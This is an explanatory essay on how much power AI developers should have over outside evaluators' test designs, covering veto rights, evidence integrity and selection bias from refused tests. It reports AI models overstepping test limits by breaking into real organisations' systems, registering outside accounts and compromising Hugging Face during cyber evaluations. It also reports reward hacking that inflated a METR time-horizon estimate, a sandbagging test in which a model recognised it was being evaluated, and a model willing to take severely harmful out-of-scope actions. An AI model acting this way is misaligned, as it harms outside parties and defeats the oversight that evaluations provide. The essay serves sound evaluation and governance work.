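# Developer review and veto of third-party AI evaluation designs

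## Who decides what in an outside evaluation

A third-party AI evaluation is a test of an AI system by an organisation that did not build it. The developer is the company that built the system and controls access to it. The evaluator is the outside organisation that tests the system and reports what it finds, and may be a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research group such as METR or a security firm such as Irregular. Developers invite or pay for most of these tests and hold the model, logs and technical documents that evaluators need, so they can set conditions. A developer may ask to see the tests beforehand, to change some of them or to leave some out. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) describes frontier AI companies as largely in control of the whole process,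 including who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret it.

People outside the evaluation, such as regulators, hospitals deciding whether to buy the system, and other researchers, rely on the report. They seldom see the test items and often cannot repeat the test, so they depend on what the evaluator writes.

The developer, the evaluator and the reader want different things. A developer about to release a model wants a high score on a coding test it can advertise, but a low score on a test of dangerous capability, because a high one may delay the release or oblige it to add safeguards. It also has reasons to want accurate results, since if it misjudges what its model can do to other people's computers, the mistake is likely to become public. The evaluator wants findings worth publishing and access to the next model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan,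 Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on the pressure researchers feel, when they depend on a company's infrastructure, to avoid findings that might lose them that access. The reader wants to know what the system does. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, argued for outside evaluation in a keynote summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, saying that at present "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

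How much it matters who designs a test depends on what the test is for. *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, sorts outside assessments by function. In a confirmatory assessment, the assessor checks the developer's own work by re-running its tests, reviewing its methods or following its reasoning from results to conclusions. In a robustness assessment, the assessor examines the same safety claims with other methods, "developed and selected at the discretion of the assessor". In the third type, supplementation, outside experts help with the developer's internal testing. Developer control over the design does limited damage to a confirmatory assessment, which examines the developer's own design anyway, although the assessor should still choose which results to re-run. It does much more damage to a robustness assessment,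 because the second method is useful only if somebody else chose it, and a developer that edits it can reintroduce its own blind spots.

### An invented evaluation, stage by stage

Suppose an outside group wants to test whether an unreleased model could help someone with modest skill break into a company's computer network. The group and its numbers are fictional, but real evaluators face the same choices at each of six stages: scope, access, design and items, running the test, analysis, and report.

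Scope covers the claim being tested, the version of the model and the uses that count. The group's question is about a person working with the model. A developer that controlled the scope could narrow the question to whether the model can carry out an attack alone. That is usually harder for the model, so the answer is more likely to be reassuring. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (from before February 2025) says the legitimacy of outside evaluators depends partly on their having no conflict of interest when they choose which risks to test.

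Next the group needs access to the model. The developer could supply only the version it plans to sell, which refuses many requests about hacking. The group would then struggle to tell whether the model is unable to break into a network or is just refusing to, so UK AISI also asks for a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. The developer could also decide how long access lasts. In UK AISI's scheme, light automated tests take a few days, while the deepest tier, in which experts attack the model by hand, can take several weeks. A ten-day limit would probably rule out the deepest tier without any discussion of whether it was needed.

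At the design stage, the group writes forty items, the single tasks that make up the test, with ten for each step of an intrusion: finding a way in, stealing passwords, moving from one machine to the next, and copying data out. It also decides how to score them. Partial marks show how near a model is to a danger level it has not yet reached, and all-or-nothing scoring hides this. The developer could strike items, or leave them all in place and change the scoring. Adan and colleagues distinguish "content authority", the power to supply tasks, from "framework authority", the power to decide what counts as harm, which metrics apply, and how the analysis is done. In a 2025 joint exercise among government AI institutes, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing, but these were scored with other institutes' instruments, so it did not control what the scores meant.

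To run the test, the group then connects the model to a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and works on elicitation, which means trying to draw out the model's strongest performance. The developer could insist on running everything on its own servers with its own harness, cap the number of attempts, or log every prompt and so keep the test items for later. UK AISI mentions guarantees against logging as one protection.

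Evaluators and developers can disagree about how to analyze the results. If a model solves an item in two attempts out of ten, an attacker who can try ten times would count that as a success, but a developer with a say over the analysis might prefer to report an average of 20%. Someone also has to decide whether a refusal counts as a failure and which runs to discard as technical faults.

The report is the last stage. The developer could correct errors of fact, ask for redaction (the removal of specified passages before publication), delay the report until after the launch, or forbid it.

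### From being informed to a veto

A developer may have more or less power at any of these stages. The terms below run from the weakest power to the strongest, except for the indirect veto, which comes last because it can exist alongside any of the others.

| Power | Definition | In the intrusion test |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | The developer learns what the evaluator will do and has no formal say. | The group sends the developer its plan and starts on Monday. |
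| Right to comment | The developer sees the design and may object, but the evaluator decides. | The developer objects that two items rely on obsolete software. The group replaces one and keeps the other. |
| Right of approval | Nothing in the design may go ahead until the developer agrees. | The group waits for a signature on all forty items. |
| Veto | The developer can stop a test, an item or a method outright. | The developer strikes the ten items on moving between machines. The other thirty go ahead. |
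| Indirect veto | The developer stops a test without refusing it, by withholding access, time, money or permission to use the system. | The developer accepts all forty items, then closes the group's account before it reaches the last ten. |

If a developer has a veto, a test goes ahead unless the developer objects, but if it has a right of approval, the test can't start until it agrees. A developer with a right of approval can therefore block a test by not replying. When a launch is three weeks away, a short delay may be enough to prevent the test from happening before release.

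The indirect veto is harder to recognise because nobody has to say no. Adan and colleagues explain how it is possible by separating design authority (deciding what the test is) from infrastructure authority (controlling computing power, data, funding and model access). They examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. African researchers designed the benchmarks Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench but ran them on resources that others controlled. Uhura, for example, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic partly with free credits from OpenAI. Adan and colleagues rated the independence of all three as partial. Only SAfriSenti and a project by the Ugandan group Sunbird AI had both kinds of authority, and only those two were rated high.

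Adan and colleagues acknowledge that twelve cases can show a pattern but cannot support a statistical claim. They also count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so their definitions build in some of the link. The pattern concerns dependence on providers in general, not only developers blocking tests they dislike. Still, it supports the narrower point that an evaluator can control the whole design and be unable to carry it out unless someone else cooperates.

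A developer can indirectly veto a test without bad intent. If its security team takes three weeks to open an account, a two-week test fails just as it would if the developer had refused access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers give evaluators working inside the company any further access they request unless there is a specific reason to deny it, and that developers tell them the reason. This would at least help evaluators tell whether a developer has denied access or is only slow to grant it.

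### Design or publication, disclosed or hidden

A developer can keep an evaluation's results from readers by vetoing either its design or its publication, but a veto over design also prevents anyone from getting the scores. If the developer blocks only the report, the group has still run its forty items. The group and the developer both know the scores, and a regulator with the right powers could demand them.

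A company may claim the power to review what outside evaluators publish without claiming power over their methods. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside teams apply their own methods, while OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. UMass Chan Medical School, which assesses clinical AI systems, gives companies less power, in effect only a right to comment on the report. Applicants may check a draft for factual accuracy, but the check does not change the criteria that the assessors set beforehand.

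Either veto can be disclosed or hidden. If the veto in the intrusion test were disclosed, the group would state in its report that it wrote ten items on moving between machines and that the developer refused them, and would explain why. If the veto were hidden, the group would describe a thirty-item test without mentioning the refused items. The group could also disclose the veto partially, by reporting only that "some items" did not run. Readers would then know that something was missing but not what.

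The same goes for any scope limitation, meaning a limit the examined party sets on what the examiner may test or see. Kalkar and colleagues want reports to separate what passed, what failed and what the evaluator lacked the information to assess, and to allow "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a developer gains nothing by withholding information.

A developer that controls what an evaluator publishes can also hide its veto over the evaluation's design. In contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, confidential information includes the terms of the agreement itself. An evaluator under such a clause might need permission to tell readers what the developer had the right to refuse.

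### Reviews that look similar

Other arrangements also have someone review a plan before work starts, and defenders of developer review can point to the good reputation these have. They differ in who reviews the plan, what the reviewer stands to gain or lose, and which objections count.

An ethics committee checks whether a study treats its participants properly. Its members are supposed to have no stake in the result, and they may not reject a study because a finding would embarrass a manufacturer. In peer review, other specialists judge whether the methods can support the conclusions. These reviewers may be rivals or may be wrong, but a journal editor or a funder picks them. A developer reviewing the intrusion test has a larger stake in the outcome than almost anyone, and unless a contract limits its grounds, it can object for any reason, including one it doesn't disclose.

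Preregistration means recording the design and planned analysis, with a date, before anyone knows the results. It guards against evaluators changing the method afterwards to get a better story, and an evaluator can do it without anyone's permission. In an internal version that UK AISI described, staff wrote up the methods, scoring and expected form of the results, and the institute's own research directors and outside advisers reviewed and approved them before staff began setting up the model for testing. Separately, UK AISI was trying to work out how much to show the companies, so that it could earn trust in its results without revealing its full testing method.

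Agreed safety rules for a hazardous test come closest to a veto, and they are needed. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) described two accidents in outside tests of its models' hacking ability. In one, UK AISI had given the models live internet access so they could fetch tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the filters that normally block such work. UK AISI named the networks that were in scope but did not specify how the models could use the internet. It later found 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Two of these involved an OpenAI model, whose actions included registering accounts with outside providers. In the other accident, at Irregular, a misconfigured test environment was connected to the internet and the name of a fictional target matched a real domain. The model broke into the real website. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope with evaluators,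 assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and sets conditions for stopping a test.

Rules like these are meant to prevent harm to outsiders, which the evaluator has as much reason to want as the developer. Requiring the intrusion test to run on a sealed network, with the usual tools copied inside, still lets the group investigate its whole question, whereas banning any item on moving between machines removes a quarter of it. But a sincere safety rule can also change the result, so readers need to know about it. UK AISI enabled internet access to make its test more realistic, and a model tested without it might score lower than it would in an attacker's hands.

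### Evidence integrity

Evidence integrity is the degree to which a reported result means what readers would think it means if they knew the stated method. The definition depends on how much of the method the evaluator states. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a page from Canada's industry department, asks for enough disclosure that readers can assess an evaluation's quality and limits. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* gives a more specific list: the system tested, its tools and harness, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. All of these describe the test that ran, so a reader could have every one of them and still not know that the evaluator had planned a different test.

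In the forty-item example, the developer removes the ten items on moving between machines, and the model solves 6 of the remaining 30. The group correctly reports a success rate of 20%. If the model would have solved 8 of the ten removed items, its rate on the original test would have been 14 out of 40, or 35%, with most of the successes on a step that the published test left out. A reader who takes the 20% as a measure of help with network intrusion would then draw a reasonable but wrong conclusion from an accurate report.

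The reader is equally mistaken whatever the developer's motive, even if it removed the ten items out of sincere worry about safety. If the group reports the refusal, the ten scores are still missing, but the reader knows that the 20% covers only three of the four steps of an intrusion and can treat the fourth as unknown. By the same definition, a developer's test of its own model can have high evidence integrity if the company describes what it did and what it left out, and an independent evaluator's test can have low integrity if the evaluator does not.

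## Reasons to let the developer review a test design

A developer can use its review to find mistakes in a test design, as well as to remove inconvenient items. In the forty-item intrusion test, the developer's engineers might notice that no model could solve two of the items because the group forgot to supply a file they depend on. If the group adds the file, the published score will more accurately reflect the model's ability, as readers will expect it to.

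Four arguments support letting developers review a test design: they can spot errors, they know how to get full performance out of their models, some tests are dangerous to run, and some designs expose secrets or personal data. Even if all four are right, it doesn't follow that a test should need the developer's approval. A right to comment, or a veto that covers only safety, might be enough.

### Errors in the test

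One argument for review is that tests contain mistakes that change scores, the developer will find some the evaluator would miss, and fixing them makes the result more accurate.

OpenAI calls broken test problems common enough to treat as a standard risk in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Its examples include wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions, missing files, and scoring that demands details the task never mentioned. Other faults inflate scores. A model may find a shortcut that earns marks without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking, or it may have seen the answers in its training data.

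Developers may be better placed to find some of these problems. They have watched the model fail on many other tests and may recognise when a crashed tool, rather than the model, caused a failure. But the largest correction that OpenAI describes came from an evaluator. METR measures a model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, in human working time, at which it predicts the model will succeed at a chosen rate. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI presents this as METR's work and doesn't mention playing any part in it. Reading the design in advance might not have helped much, since the shortcuts a model will find are hard to predict until it has run.

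Evaluators need the developer's help for some checks. Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose if it understood that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly. But Apollo also read its reasoning traces, the records of its intermediate reasoning, and found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an evaluation in 52% of these samples, compared with 0% of the comparison samples. OpenAI supplies such traces to METR and Apollo, and without them Apollo would have had only the reassuring answers. Apollo needed access to these records, but it didn't need OpenAI to review its design.

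A right to comment is enough for finding errors. The developer sends a list of items it considers faulty, and the evaluator fixes the ones that are. A stubborn or hurried evaluator might ignore a valid complaint and publish a false result, but the developer can then publish its objection and let other specialists check the item. A right of approval would let the developer win the dispute whether or not it was correct.

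### Correcting errors in one direction

Developers who review a test have a reason to report only the errors that hurt them. Suppose a model scores 60 on a 100-item test, but the evaluator has wrongly failed it on five items and wrongly passed it on five others. These mistakes cancel out, so the correct score is also 60. The developer reports only the five items wrongly marked as failures. The evaluator checks them, agrees on all five, and raises the score to 65, which is five points too high even though each correction was valid.

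On a test of dangerous capability, the developer might prefer a low score and report only the five wrong passes, which would lower the score to 55.

One-sided correction sometimes makes a score more accurate. If the uncorrected score is 60, with *f* wrong failures and *p* wrong passes, the correct score is 60 + *f* − *p*. Correcting only the failures gives 60 + *f*, which is too high by *p*. Correcting nothing leaves the score off by the difference between *f* and *p*. One-sided correction therefore brings the score closer to the truth only when *f* is more than twice *p*. With nine wrong failures and one wrong pass, for example, the correct score is 68, and a one-sided review gives 69, which is much closer than 60. But an evaluator who has looked only at the items on the developer's list doesn't know what *p* is.

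None of this requires dishonesty. Engineers tend to investigate failures because a failure gives them something to fix, and a pass seldom does. The GPT-5.4 estimate shows how much can depend on the passes. METR disqualified successes, and its estimate fell by more than half. A company that wanted to advertise a 13-hour time horizon would have had little reason to point them out. (OpenAI does advise evaluators to look for errors in both directions.)

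The evaluator can deal with this by checking passes as carefully as failures, either all of them or a random sample of both. It can also decide disputes without knowing which way they will move the score. In *IB2*, a benchmark of AI systems for office work, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) made decisions about failed responses without seeing whether the answers were correct, and never changed an answer key after seeing a vendor's response.

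Asking for comments before the test runs also helps, because nobody yet knows which items the model will pass. But a developer that receives the items can find out by trying them on the model, and it could also train on them. If the developer must also approve the design, it can refuse to sign until the evaluator makes the five corrections it wants, without waiting for the other five.

### Getting full performance out of the model

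A capability test is meant to measure what a model can do. An evaluator with a poor harness or a small budget will get a score that is too low, and the developer can help because it has spent far longer working out what makes the model perform well. On a dangerous-capability test, the public has as much interest in good elicitation as anyone, since a score that is too low gives false reassurance.

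OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 performs better in its simulated networks when the harness uses compaction, which preserves the context a model needs during a long task. An outside evaluator that omitted compaction would underestimate the model, so OpenAI sends evaluators specific guidance on elicitation. It also asks evaluators measuring its models' capabilities to use Codex, its coding agent, for at least a baseline run, because users are likely to rely on the same interface.

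Evaluators can discover other things without the developer's help. When UK AISI raised the budget on a simulated network from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. This figure comes from OpenAI's account, and OpenAI doesn't claim to have suggested the change. An evaluator with enough money can learn that a larger token budget helps by trying one, unless the developer has capped its use. The evaluator is much less likely to discover a harness feature it has never heard of.

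In another test, the evaluator and the developer split the work. UK AISI's experts found the stronger method of attack, using Codex to build their own harness against GPT-5.5's safeguards, and applied it to malicious requests that OpenAI had provided.

One objection to relying on the developer is that a developer that wants a low score on a dangerous-capability test has a reason to withhold its best elicitation methods. It might also argue that the evaluator's budget is unrealistically large. This can be fair. OpenAI warns that safeguard tests with too much budget could overstate how likely or severe a problem is, and an attack that costs a fortune in computing is less worrying than one that costs ten dollars. But a developer could make the same complaint about almost any expensive test.

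The evaluator can take the developer's advice without giving up its own method. Suppose a model solves 40% of the tasks in Codex and 55% in the evaluator's harness. The evaluator should publish both figures, and readers should treat 55% as the better guide to what the model can do. If the developer's advice raises the figure to 70%, that is a better guide still. If they disagree about the budget, the evaluator can report results at several budgets along with the expected cost of each success, as OpenAI itself recommends. Readers can then decide which attackers could afford that cost.

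A developer can give advice about a test without having power over it, so a right of approval adds nothing useful. If anything, the developer may say too little. Approval rights wouldn't address that problem, but a duty to disclose the best elicitation methods it knows would.

Requiring each developer's approval could also damage tests that compare companies. OpenAI distinguishes a test of a system's strongest performance from a controlled comparison, in which every system gets the same tasks, scoring and budget, and either a shared harness or a fixed set of them. METR's time-horizon work is a controlled comparison that uses a small set of standard harnesses. When METR changed its task suite and the software it ran on, it reported the change and retested models. If each developer could refuse to take part without its preferred harness, a ranking of models would partly reflect differences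 between harnesses. There is a milder version of this problem with the open-source version of Codex, which OpenAI suggests as a possible shared harness for coding tests, because a rival might reasonably suspect that it suits OpenAI's models best.

### Preventing harm during the test

One argument for review is safety. A test can hurt people who never agreed to take part in it, and the developer may know things about the model that would help prevent this. Somebody must therefore be able to stop an unsafe test, and the developer is a natural candidate because it supplies the model. The argument is strongest for tests of hacking ability, which evaluators often run with the usual safeguards off.

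Several such tests went wrong in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Claude's task in each case was to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The test environments, supplied by Irregular, did have internet access, and neither company had noticed. Anthropic found the incidents by searching 141,006 test runs. In September, it disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that this search had missed. OpenAI's accident at Irregular was similar, and according to the cybersecurity news site The Record, Meta also said that its models had reached the public internet during testing there.

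A second reader might have caught some of these mistakes by reading the test design. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it believed a fictional company name in one test matched no real organisation, and it blames human oversight for the mistake. A reviewer could have looked the name up. The open connection was harder to catch by reading, because both companies thought the environment was sealed. Someone would have had to test the connection before the run.

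The accident in UK AISI's own testing had other causes, since the institute had allowed internet access on purpose. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. UK AISI also says that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved. A developer's review could help with this, because the developer is likely to know first how much more its new model can do.

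At the end of August, in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company described what it now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- The test runs in a sealed environment with no internet access by default, and the evaluator verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before the test, the model itself probes the environment for weaknesses, under close human supervision.
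- The evaluator confirms that each task has a solution.
- Every prompt says what is in and out of scope, as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") and not as a claim about the environment.
- A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network activity during the run, and ends the run if the model goes out of scope.

If a test needs internet access, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they could reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope.

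The best objection is that developers have made the same mistakes in tests they controlled completely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. This happened during OpenAI's internal evaluations, so no outside evaluator's design was to blame. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI could have removed or repaired any of them. Anthropic wrote the inaccurate prompts in the Irregular tests, and it says its pre-release testing did not predict the behaviour that followed.

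Developers are not reliable safety reviewers, but a second check can be worth having if it sometimes catches what the first one missed. The evaluator may know the test environment better and the developer may know the model better, which favours a joint check in which either side can stop the run. If the developer alone held that power, Irregular could not have objected to Anthropic's prompt.

There is good reason to give the developer a veto limited to safety grounds, rather than only a right to comment. If an evaluator ignores a warning about an open connection, someone else's systems may be broken into, and publishing a disagreement doesn't help the victim. This doesn't justify a right of approval over the whole design, because scoring choices, such as how to average results or whether to give partial credit, don't create that risk. If the evaluator ignores a complaint about scoring, readers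 get a worse number, but the developer can publicly explain what is wrong with it.

Even a veto limited to safety can affect what a test measures. Most of Anthropic's conditions concern only the test environment, but the requirement that every task have a solution also restricts the questions an evaluator can ask. After the incidents, Anthropic added to its own testing a deliberately misconfigured exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, to find out whether a model would go beyond that scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models in roughly 30%. An outside evaluator that followed the solvability condition strictly could not run that test, although it measures the behaviour that caused the incidents. Anthropic ran its version as a simulation, so a developer with a safety veto should have to consider whether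 the evaluator could run a risky item safely before ruling it out.

### Protecting secrets and personal data

Some tests require more than questioning a model, and the evaluator may want its weights (the learned numbers that make it work), its training data, or records of conversations with real users. The developer has spent heavily on the weights and may have promised users that it would protect their conversations. On this argument, the developer should see the test design first so that it can object if the test would expose either.

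*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts the risks of outside access into seven categories, including theft of the model, accidental exposure and compromised login credentials. The report, which the British security think tank RUSI published with support from Google, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The risk depends heavily on what the evaluator can see. With "black-box" access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs. With "white-box" access, it can also examine the weights, training data and internal workings. Deeper access allows more rigorous tests but increases the security risk.

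The objection is that when secrets are at risk, the risk usually comes from the evaluator's access or report, and seldom from the test questions. The forty intrusion items would reveal nothing about the model's weights, so the need to protect the weights doesn't justify giving the developer power over the items. Companies can also invoke secrecy too easily. Hurel and colleagues describe developers restricting access over security concerns while evaluators lack the information they need, and cite earlier work warning that overly strict policies could stifle important research.

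A developer could answer that for some questions, the access can't be separated from the design. An evaluator that wants to know whether a model's internal activity reveals a hidden goal has to examine that activity. But the two sides can usually change how the evaluator gets access without changing the question. The evaluator could work on the developer's premises, or use records with the names removed. Hurel and colleagues recommend familiar security principles, such as giving evaluators only the data they need and limiting how long they have access, and assign duties to both sides.

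The developer can also protect many secrets by redacting material after the test. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), investigators spent six days working inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. Readers of such a report at least know whether the missing material matters.

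Redaction can't protect personal data that the evaluator should never have seen, or weights that someone has already copied. A right to comment is too weak for these cases, and so is a safety veto that covers only physical harm or hacking. The developer needs to be able to refuse a particular way of handling sensitive material, but it doesn't need to approve the tasks, scoring or analysis. If there is no secure way to run a test, the evaluator should report the refusal as a scope limitation.

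### Evaluation with no review at all

Stenstrom and colleagues tested eleven commercial AI systems without involving the developers, using 128 tasks that covered documents, spreadsheets, charts, tools and databases. They disclose that they consulted no vendor about the method, notified none before the runs or the paper, and gave none a right of reply, so no vendor could have softened the test. Their employer, Iterate.ai, paid the whole inference bill of $245.99, and nobody supplied free credits.

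The team made some mistakes that a conversation might have prevented. It ran all 128 tasks on one model through a hosting company, DeepInfra, and got a score of 26.12. It then ran the same model through another host, CoreWeave, and got 62.25. It later discovered that neither service could meet the test's requirements. Some tasks needed thirteen images in one request, but DeepInfra accepted only four, and CoreWeave cut off long answers at 32,768 tokens. A third host passed every check in advance, and the model scored 68.27 there, so the first score had made the model look far worse than it was.

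These companies hosted the model and didn't develop it, but the same kind of misunderstanding could arise with a developer. But asking the companies about their limits might not have been enough. CoreWeave advertised a limit of 262,144 tokens, eight times the one Stenstrom and colleagues observed, so the company might well have given them the wrong figure. The researchers found both limits by testing the services, and now recommend testing for such limits before any scored run.

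A right of reply might have been more valuable for the marking. The benchmark required answers in a strict data format. A system built on the GLM models broke this rule 24 times, but 23 of those answers contained valid data surrounded by ordinary prose. Stenstrom and colleagues acknowledge that a more lenient program could have recovered the data. The system's developer might have argued that many customers would use such a program. The researchers could have kept their rule, which they had fixed and published, and printed the objection next to the score.

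Outside criticism matters more here than for a neutral evaluator because Iterate.ai sells AI systems to businesses, and its competitors sell several of the ranked products. The full set of tasks and answers is private, and an independent two-person review of the answer key is planned but not yet done. Vendors have strong reasons to look for mistakes in the answer key that hurt them, though they may find only those. But they would have needed to see some of the private items, and Stenstrom and colleagues would have had to decide how many they could show without spoiling the test.

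## How a veto over tests changes what the results mean

A developer that can refuse a test may do so because it expects a bad result. A company that has seen its model break into practice networks has more reason to refuse an outside intrusion test than a company whose model has never managed it. If developers refuse for this reason, the systems tested will mostly be those likely to appear safe. Readers may then conclude that AI systems in general are safer than they are, even if the evaluator runs every test properly and reports it accurately. Statisticians call this selection bias. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, can be used to calculate how large the error can be.

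### A worked example

Suppose evaluators test 1,000 AI systems, 200 of which are unsafe. Before any test, a given system has a 20% chance of being unsafe. The evaluators have a sensitive test, which flags 80% of unsafe systems, and a weak test, which flags only 20%. Both tests wrongly flag 5% of safe systems. These numbers are invented, as are the veto rates below.

The gap between the tests could come simply from the number of attempts. If a model succeeds at an intrusion one time in ten, a test with 15 attempts will record at least one success 79% of the time, and a test with two attempts only 19% of the time. A developer could therefore make the sensitive test much like the weak one by capping attempts, without removing any items. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly warns that an underpowered design can miss a real effect in experiments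 on people who use AI.

If there is no veto, every system takes the sensitive test. Forty of the 200 unsafe systems get a clean result, and so do 760 of the 800 safe ones. Bayes' rule then amounts to dividing the unsafe systems with clean results by all the systems with clean results:

40 ÷ (40 + 760) = 5%

Now suppose developers can veto the sensitive test, and the evaluator runs the weak one when they do. Developers of unsafe systems veto it 60% of the time, while developers of safe systems veto it 20% of the time, perhaps because they worry about secrets or delay.

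| | Unsafe systems (200) | Safe systems (800) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer allows the sensitive test | 80 | 640 |
| Clean result on the sensitive test | 16 | 608 |
| Developer vetoes it and the weak test runs | 120 | 160 |
| Clean result on the weak test | 96 | 152 |

If the veto is hidden and reports show only that a system passed, readers can't tell the two groups apart. Of the 872 systems with clean results, 112 (12.8%) are unsafe, but a reader who assumes that every system took the sensitive test will estimate the risk at 5%.

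A report could also describe the weak test accurately but omit the veto. Readers would then calculate the risk for an ordinary system that passes the weak test, which is 160 ÷ (160 + 760), or 17%. The actual risk is 96 ÷ (96 + 152), or 39%, because developers of unsafe systems are more likely to end up with this test.

If the report discloses the veto, readers who have some idea of who tends to use vetoes can work out the 39% for themselves. They will correctly judge the system to be almost twice as risky as before anyone tested it, even though it passed. The veto alone raises the risk from 20% to 43% (120 of the 280 systems whose developers used it), and passing a weak test lowers it only slightly. A reader who treats any pass as good news would wrongly think that the risk had fallen below 20%.

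In the remaining case, the report discloses that the developer could have vetoed the sensitive test but didn't. The risk after a clean result is then 16 ÷ (16 + 608), or 2.6%. A reader who didn't know about the veto power would estimate 5%, which is too high.

The same calculation in odds shows which of the invented numbers matter most. The odds that a system is unsafe start at 1 to 4, or 0.25. A veto multiplies them by the ratio of the two veto rates, 60 ÷ 20 = 3, and a clean weak test multiplies them by 80 ÷ 95. The resulting odds are 0.63, a probability of 39%. If developers of unsafe systems used the veto only 6% of the time and developers of safe systems 2%, the ratio would still be 3, so a disclosed veto would be equally strong evidence that a system is unsafe. Hidden vetoes would distort the results much less, raising the risk after a clean result from 5% to 5.8%, because few systems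 would escape the sensitive test.

Developers of safe systems could also veto tests more often than developers of unsafe ones, since the most careful companies may have the strictest security rules. If developers of safe systems used the veto 60% of the time and developers of unsafe systems 20%, the risk after a disclosed veto and a clean result on a weak test would be under 7%, so the refusal would be mildly reassuring. Finding out which group vetoes more often in practice would require a record of refusals and later evidence about the same systems.

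### Why a disclosed refusal looks suspicious

In the example, if a developer of a safe system vetoes a test and the veto is public, readers put the system's risk at 39%. This gives the developer a reason to stop using the veto. If developers of safe systems cut their use of the veto from 20% to 5% while other developers veto as often as before, the risk after a disclosed veto and a clean weak test rises to 72%. The few developers of safe systems that still veto then have even more reason to accept the sensitive test.

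Economists call this unravelling, and two papers from 1981 showed under what conditions it continues until nobody conceals anything. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples, who can be vague about the number but can't lie. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, the buyer should conclude there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Because buyers assume the lowest number consistent with the label, the seller does best by stating the true number.

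Milgrom reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) for a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data about a product. Buyers assume that anything he conceals is unfavourable, so he conceals nothing that would matter to them.

This argument needs conditions that AI evaluation often doesn't meet. Where they are met, it suggests that a regulator could leave developers' veto over AI tests in place, publish every refusal, and wait for developers of safe systems to stop refusing.

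Readers can allow for a vetoed test only if they know that something is missing. In modeling a salesman and a buyer, Milgrom assumed that the buyer can detect when the salesman is withholding information. He suggested a way to model the case where the buyer can't tell how much data the salesman has, but left it open. A hidden veto, including one that a confidentiality clause keeps out of the report, belongs to that case.

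A refusal is strong evidence of a bad result only if the developer also knows what the test would show, and readers know that it knows. The seller in Grossman's example has counted the apples, but a developer facing a new kind of test may not know how its model will do, and may refuse for that reason. Its refusal is then evidence of uncertainty and only weak evidence of a bad result.

Disclosure also has to be easy. Grossman considered only claims that take almost no money or effort to communicate and check. Accepting an intrusion test can take up weeks of a developer's time before a launch and carries some risk of an accident. If the burden is great enough, developers of safe systems will keep refusing tests even when readers hold the refusals against them.

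Another difficulty is that a developer has more than one audience. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) argues that silence can be the safest choice for senders who are unsure what their audience wants to hear. A high score for hacking ability might win over a security company but alarm a regulator, so a developer could reasonably prefer to have no score. The post also cites field studies in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely, and in which the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings didn't display them. By analogy, a developer with an excellent reputation might refuse a test because it sees nothing to gain.

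Finally, readers have to be suspicious enough of silence, and many people aren't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which one player chose whether to show private information to another. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the other players weren't sceptical enough when nothing was disclosed, unless they got repeated feedback. Regulators have more at stake and more expertise than laboratory players, so the result may not fully apply to them. But a hospital that buys one diagnostic system every few years gets little feedback, and may never learn about problems it failed to suspect.

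### Choosing a test in order to persuade

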